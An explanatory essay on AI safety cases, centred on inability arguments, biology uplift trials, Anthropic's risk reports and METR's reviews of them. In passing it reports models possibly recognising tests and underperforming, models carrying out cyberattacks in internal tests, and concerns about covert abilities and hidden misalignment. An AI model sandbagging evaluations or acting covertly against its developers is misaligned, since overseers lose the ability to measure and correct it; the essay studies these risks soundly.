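Engineers in other industries have long had to write safety cases for dangerous systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest such argument for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

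*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show if, for example, it wanted to release a model but worried that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The company first defines the harm specifically enough that a test could provide evidence about it, such as "a person with no laboratory training uses the model to produce a known disease agent" rather than "biological misuse." This definition leaves out trained scientists and new diseases, which would need separate arguments.

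The company then looks for tasks that every route to the harm requires. Here that might be careful laboratory work, which the company can test with a proxy task that uses harmless materials. If an attacker could hire someone to do the laboratory work, a novice's failure at it would prove little. The argument therefore depends on the premise that doing harm requires the thing the machine is bad at, a premise that sceptics usually leave undefended.

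Next the company tries hard to bring out the model's full capability, which is called elicitation. The testers remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and practise writing instructions for it. Clymer and colleagues also want the testers to do the proxy tasks themselves and fine-tune the model on recordings of their work. If the model still fails, the failure is less likely to be the testers' fault.

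The company also needs a margin of safety, because its testers will have missed something and users will find better methods later. One way to measure the margin is to test the model on easier versions of the task, since a model that fails even those is far from being able to do the full task.

Finally, it has to say how long the argument lasts. Clymer and colleagues limit the claim to a "deployment window". If *a* is the success rate in the test, *g* the factor by which the testers may have underestimated it, *r* the factor by which better tools raise it each year, and *T* the level the company considers unacceptable, the argument holds for *t* years as long as

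$$a \cdot g \cdot r^{t} < T.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices finish the proxy tasks with the model's help and that the limit is 40%. Suppose also that the true rate may be twice what the testers measured, and that better tools double it every year. The rate could then be 10% at release, 20% after a year and 40% after two, so the argument holds for only two years. The company should test again well before then. If it has let people download the model, though, it can't withdraw it.

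The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, lays out the same chain for cyberattacks, from ways an attack could happen to proxy tasks, test conditions and results. It is a template, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that people in safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is taken out of service, so a document written just for launch would not be enough.

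Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be strong when a model falls far short of dangerous abilities, but they rate it "weak" for more capable systems. By the time AI can automate half of all intellectual work, they expect it to have some of the dangerous abilities too. A company would then need a different argument, which could be that its safeguards stop the model from doing harm (Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument) or that the model wouldn't do harm even if it could.

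### From paper plans to a laboratory

Researchers have tested this kind of argument more thoroughly in biology than in any other field. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported an exercise in which small teams planned biological attacks on paper. All the teams had internet access, and some also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

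OpenAI published its own study at the end of that month. It asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about making biological threats, and let half of each group use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but the differences were again not statistically significant. Gary Marcus, a critic of the models, objected that OpenAI's statistical test was too strict and that the results were worrying.

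Researchers usually assume no effect until the data show one. This makes sense when a company claims its drug works. But a company that claims its model doesn't help attackers should have to show that any help is small, because a study with too little data will usually find "no significant difference" even if the model does help. The relevant number is therefore the top of the plausible range for the model's effect.

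Anthropic could no longer make the argument for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 with extra safeguards against biological and similar weapons. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. In the company's own trial, people who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a written plan as people who had only the internet.

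Laboratory work takes much more than a written plan. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the summer of 2025 for 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and all had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked.

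The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out what to request from the stockroom. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, one of which was keeping a cell culture alive.

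| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only four people in that group succeeded, compared with five in the internet group. The plausible range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

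Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little. A very large effect is unlikely, and it is possible that there was no effect.

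Between the second week and the eighth, participants using the models became less confident that the models were helping, while those in the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, programmers continued to believe that AI had sped them up when it had not. The lab participants may have been more realistic because dead cells are harder to misjudge than time spent programming.

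It is hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates the danger. The organisers provided a working laboratory and the materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them, all of which a real attacker would have to manage without. On the other side, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of the worst case. (One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.)

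*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for work at a computer. Language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to experts or past them, though they made no real difference on a test of long written answers about virology. Taken alone, such tests make novices seem far more dangerous than the laboratory trial suggests. But they also show how much of the thinking the models can already do, which the trial does not reveal and which matters more for people who have the practical skills.

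### Two thresholds

By late 2026 Anthropic still argued that its models were too limited to help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon, but it no longer made that argument about existing ones. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower threshold, for help with existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with new kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

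The trial with 153 novices doesn't contradict the decision about the lower threshold, because it tested models more than a year older. Participants did use Opus 4, but the trial doesn't prove that the safeguards of May 2025 were unnecessary, because its results came out nine months after that model's release and still allow for a sizeable effect. Anthropic also has evidence that outsiders lack. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and of misuse attempts that the company had blocked, in a reply that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced in October. He also called the safeguards commercially costly, which makes it less likely that the company invented the danger to advertise its models.

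If a model can't help people cause harm, that limit protects people even when its safeguards are switched off. Once a company gives up the claim that its model can't help, it depends on keeping those safeguards running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months without the classifiers that screen for biological weapons. After finding the gap, the company judged the risk less favourably than it had in February. The actual danger was probably small, because contractors are a less worrying group than the general public.

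### How these arguments wear out

Weak elicitation is the most common fault. Testers have weeks to work with a model, far less than the years that users have. Even fine-tuning can miss an ability, for example if the model could do the task in a way that the human demonstrations didn't cover. It is hard to know in advance how far tests will underestimate a model, but the gap can be large, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could.

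The tools built around a model keep improving after its release. Auto-GPT appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, and ARC could not have tested the model with every program that people would later build around it. This didn't matter for GPT-4 because its abilities were far enough below a dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues are cautious even about GPT-2. They think it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but say it is difficult to rule out that later additions could make a model dangerous, so they ask for a large safety margin.

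Tests also stop being informative when they saturate, meaning that a model passes nearly everything in them. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate several weeks of advanced research fully and reliably. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and it had also seen the model choose poor measures of success in an open-ended task. Those are reasonable grounds, but METR was relying on judgement rather than on a test the model had failed. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

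When tests can no longer show that a model lacks an ability, companies turn to less rigorous evidence. To show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, Anthropic surveyed its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion in May because, in the roughly three months since the release, the model had done poorly on METR's own tests and nobody had reported it automating an important field. Evidence gathered after release is often the best evidence that a model lacks an ability, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release the model.

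Anthropic's next report had the same problem. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. It instead looked for "a doubling of the pace of progress", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), compared with the pace before AI sped up the work. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's separate estimate for October, roughly double the old pace, is too uncertain to show whether the company has passed such a threshold.

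### What METR's October review rested on

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that its models might act against the company's wishes in important settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that it did so because of recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three models had carried out during internal tests.

The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now involves much more than inability. Only the first of its eight main claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, is about what they can do. Others are that hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with the developer's) is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

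Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

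The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no cuts, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions. A veto would be more likely to hide criticism than to produce it, so the critical findings are probably more trustworthy than the favorable ones.

Sceptics can fairly cite this review. Twelve years after Brooks told people to relax, independent experts who take the risk seriously were still saying that AI systems weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe on their own. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on "the limited capabilities of Opus 4". But limited ability is an uncomfortable safety argument for a company that is working to make its models more capable. By August, Anthropic's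 staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. If limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection shrinks with each better model, and METR found the safeguards that would have to replace it to be the weaker part of the case.

### Who has to prove what

Brooks and a company that makes an inability argument can both start from a machine's failure at something, but they respond differently when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2014 Brooks thought that predictions about human-level AI were guesses, and he advised people not to worry. In 2025 Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon, and it added safeguards. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that there was no danger, rather than expecting worried people to show that there was one, as Brooks did.

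Which of them should have to prove it depends on what a mistake would cost. Safeguards are worth having if

$$pL > C,$$

where *p* is the chance that they prevent a disaster, *L* the loss from the disaster and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If they cost $10 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Nobody has to believe that the disaster is likely, or even that it is more than a remote possibility.

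Proving inability by counting failures takes many attempts. To conclude with the usual 95% confidence that an attempt succeeds less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row, far more than a trial with 153 people can provide. Easier proxy tasks reduce the testing needed. If a model can't do even a simplified version of one step, testers can be fairly sure it can't carry out the whole plan, without running the plan thousands of times.

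Brooks was not releasing a product, so it would be unfair to hold his essay to this standard. He also gave reasons, and some of the abilities he said AI lacked would make good proxy tasks. But he had no way of finding out when AI had gained them, apart from waiting. The physicists at Los Alamos took on the burden of proof with a calculation before the first atomic test. AI companies can't do a similar calculation, so they have to rely on samples of a model's behaviour.

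One reasonable objection to putting the burden on the developer is that nobody can prove beyond doubt that a useful tool will never help anyone do harm, so a strict enough rule would keep harmless products off the market. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 turned out to be unnecessary, and filters for biological weapons can get in the way of legitimate biologists. These drawbacks belong in *C*, and for a weak model with a wide margin they can easily outweigh the benefit.

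The companies also decide much of what they have to prove. Anthropic chooses its thresholds, runs most of the tests and writes the report. Its August report changed the thresholds for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, since a definition written years earlier may not fit later models. But a threshold is supposed to commit a company before it knows how its next model will score, and it can't do that if the company can change it when a model gets close.
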